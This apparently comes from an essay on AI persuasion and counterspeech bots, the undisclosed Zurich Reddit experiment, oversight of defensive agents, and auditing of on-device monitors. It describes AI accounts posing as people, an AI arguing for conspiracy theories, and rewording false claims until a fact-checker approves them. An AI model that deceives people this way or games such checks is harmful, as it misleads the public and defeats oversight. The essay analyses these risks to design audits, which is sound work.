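Telling people a bot's purpose may not make it less persuasive, which would remove a strong reason for operators to hide it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment, changing one feature at a time. The researchers told 132 participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another 131 as a debate. Neither change noticeably reduced the effect. The only change that substantially reduced it was instructing the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

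The researchers designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so disclosure could still reduce it by less than half. The study also tested only disclosure of the AI's purpose, not disclosure that an AI wrote the arguments, because everyone in it knew they were talking to an AI. Costello and colleagues' study of the two shootings cites an experiment in which the AI's arguments also worked on people who thought they came from a human expert, which suggests that the arguments matter more than who people think is making them.

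This weakens the practical case for secrecy, at least for bots that rely on facts. But the participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, whereas a stranger on social media who sees "automated reply" may scroll past.

Under the EU's AI Act, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious, but a chatbot doesn't generally have to tell them that it is trying to change their minds.

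### Replies in public

Unlike debunking chatbots, counterspeech bots reply in public to people who didn't ask for a conversation. The 2023 review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* found that counterspeech reduced hateful posting in some studies and provoked more of it in others.

In an early field test, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 automated replies under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* reports that engagement fell by more than 20% among tweets with at least ten views. A reply can therefore have an effect similar to demotion, though the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. EU law entitles users to a statement of reasons when a platform demotes their posts for breaking its rules, but not when an automated reply is posted under them.

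Tailoring replies to the person might make them more persuasive. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used 36 methods to generate replies to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some methods used the preceding messages, and some also used ten of the commenter's earlier posts. Two groups of crowdworkers, of 2,444 and 2,353 people, rated replies from seven of the methods.

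Raters in the first group, who saw only the comment and the reply, thought that a model given both kinds of context wrote replies that were more suitable and more likely to persuade the comment's author than the same model did without that context. Four versions that the researchers had trained further did worse than the generic replies. The persuasion ratings are guesses about what would persuade somebody else, since the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies tailored to a hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

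Personalising replies has an uncertain benefit and requires profiling people without their consent. An operator should have to show that generic replies work less well before collecting people's posting histories.

Cima and colleagues' results also give auditors reason to be wary of automated measures of text quality, which ranked the versions very differently from human raters. One version did well on those measures, but 91% of its replies made no recognisable attempt at moderation, and 9% of its replies were toxic.

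A bot's replies also affect the people who read them. In *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 52 people in China who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent each read eight hateful posts and a bot's replies. They gave the bot 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. In interviews, some said a good reply encouraged them to join in, while others felt they no longer needed to. A poor reply discouraged some people and provoked others into correcting it.

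One participant said that "people usually won't argue with a robot" and would mostly accept its judgment. That is worrying if the bot is wrong, and participants noticed replies in which the bot misread a post or treated a mild opinion as an attack. The study measured intentions in an experiment, so it can't show whether bots reduce the number of people who speak up on a real platform.

Another approach is to let people write the reply with an AI's help. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, Schmidt and Koch (2026) had ten people answer three hateful posts alone, then answer the same posts with a tool. The tool required their own ideas and offered three drafts to edit. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher, especially for empathy (3.98 out of 5, against 3.11 for the unassisted replies). But the raters agreed very little with each other, and practice may explain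 some of the gain. Replies also took longer with the tool, averaging 3.9 minutes instead of 2.5.

Participants felt responsible for what they had written, which is an advantage over a bot. However, the tool's instructions put its own guidelines above the user's wishes, and several people who wanted to sound angry or sarcastic got conciliatory drafts. If thousands of people used one such tool, its supplier could shift the tone or politics of a debate even though every reply came from a real person. A coordination detector might also flag these users, because their posts would resemble each other.

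### What secrecy cost in Zurich

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, and its members didn't know about the experiment. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers used another AI to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

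The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted, but they wanted the experiment to go ahead, and the deception was part of its design. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

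Members learned of the experiment from the moderators in April 2025, too late to refuse or withdraw. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers had claimed in an early draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Outsiders can't properly check that claim without the full study, so the secrecy also deprived the experiment of most of its scientific value. Forum members who changed their minds now have reason to wonder whether a real person persuaded them.

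Research on harmful persuasion can be done with consent and debriefing. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants gave consent and named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Participants it had argued to convince were told afterwards that it might have used false information, and another AI then rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Auditors also need to see a bot's instructions, because the study shows that the same model can spread conspiracy theories or debunk them depending on what its operator tells it to do.

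### Would the proposed conditions work?

Schroeder and colleagues call defensive agents perhaps the most perilous of the countermeasures they discuss, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. They would allow such agents only with independent oversight, publicly auditable criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and clear labels on everything the agents publish. The agents should also act only where someone has detected and verified manipulation.

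The Zurich case suggests that a purely advisory oversight body is not enough. The body would need the power to stop the agent and to approve any change to the agent's instructions or targets, and the operator shouldn't choose its members. It can't read every message in a live conversation, so it would have to approve the instructions beforehand and check a random sample of conversations later. To test the body, an authorised outsider could secretly add a forbidden instruction to a trial copy of the agent and measure how long the change goes unnoticed.

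Public criteria are harder to get right. Operators can find a campaign by judging how accounts behave rather than whether their claims are true, but an agent that answers the campaign has to say something about those claims, so its operator must decide which are false. Operators can limit this problem by confining agents to easily checked facts, such as polling times, or to reporting that a group of accounts appears to be coordinated.

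The definition of manipulation can also be very broad. In the AI Watchdog experiment, one of the scripted manipulations encouraged people on holiday to indulge in high-calorie food, which many people would call ordinary advice. Before an operator adopts a definition, two panels with opposing politics could apply it to the same past cases with the names of parties removed. If the panels often disagreed, the definition would leave too much to the judgment of whoever runs the system.

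Labels have the best evidence behind them, but a label that reads only "AI" doesn't identify who is behind the message. Participants in the experiments above were never told that a government or party was running the AI, and knowing this might well change how they respond. Labels can also disappear when someone posts a screenshot or copies the text. The AI Act requires labels on AI-written text about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so edited drafts can go unlabelled.

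The rule about verified manipulation conflicts with the need for speed. Costello and colleagues found that within a week of the attempt on Trump's life, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard claims that it was staged. A careful investigation can easily take longer. But acting on unverified flags would be worse. An agent that replied to every account flagged by the detector in the earlier example would publicly accuse 99,000 innocent people of manipulation.

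Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents could prepare communities for a campaign before it takes hold, when there is nothing yet to verify. The two ideas are compatible only if early messages stick to general information and don't single out any person or group. Even after verification, many of those repeating a campaign's claims will be real people who believe them, and an agent shouldn't treat these people as part of the operation.

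### Can anyone audit a monitor on the user's own device?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow manipulative advice. A company that collected data from a monitor of such conversations could work out which of its users are easiest to influence. The researchers therefore want the analysis to run on the user's own device, although their prototype sent each exchange to a server they ran.

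Local analysis may be less accurate, because the best of the nine open models tested has 70 billion parameters and is too large for most laptops. On the selection test, it agreed with the script 92% of the time, compared with between 40% and 88% for the others. In the experiment itself, its agreement fell to about 80%.

Keeping conversations on the user's device also hides them from auditors, but auditors can do much of their work without them. An auditor can install the same software and run it on thousands of prepared conversations, including matched ones that differ only in the party or brand mentioned. The supplier would have to publish a hash of each version so that users' devices could confirm they were running the one the auditor tested. Otherwise, the supplier could send some users a different version.

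Prepared conversations can't show how the monitor behaves in real ones, but devices can report totals without exposing individuals. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many users received a warning about a particular party last month. Each device tosses a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. If a share *y* of devices answer yes, the true share is

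*p* = 2*y* − 0.5.

With 10,000 devices, the margin of error is about two percentage points, and no single answer reveals whether the device's user received a warning. This method would expose a monitor that suddenly began warning people about one party. To find out whether the warnings were justified, the auditor would still need volunteers to share some of their conversations.

### What an auditor would measure

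| Question | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Fact-check a random sample of its claims | False claims, or more certainty than the evidence allowed |
| Does it raise false alarms? | Run it on honest conversations | People reject good advice |
| Is it even-handed? | Give it equally false claims from rival camps, and some true ones | It challenges one camp more often or more harshly |
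| What does it do to beliefs? | Leave it switched off for a random group of consenting users and survey everyone, then again months later | People also stop believing things that are true |
| What does it do to debate? | Compare discussions with and without the bot | Fewer people reply |

Even-handedness needs its own test because accurate corrections can still favour one party, as with AI-written notes. The test of beliefs is the most important and the most expensive. If people's answers vary by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as they did in the shootings experiments, comparing 1,000 people who used the bot with 1,000 who didn't would measure its average effect to within about 1.8 points.

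To learn whether the bot affects left-wing and right-wing users equally, an auditor would need 1,000 people with the bot and 1,000 without it on each political side. Even then, the margin of error would grow to about 2.5 points. If the average effect were 7 points, the audit would detect a bot that moved one side twice as far as the other, but it could miss one that moved one side by 8 points and the other by 6. Adjusting for what people believed at the start would narrow the margin somewhat.

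Auditors should also test how easily outsiders can exploit the system. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) lists 32 risks of automated fact-checkers. In one scenario, someone keeps rewording a false claim until the system rates it as true, then posts the rating as an endorsement. If the system wrongly approved 1% of false claims at random, someone who tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Real errors are not random, so an auditor would have to try many rewordings of the same claims and report how often at least one gets through.
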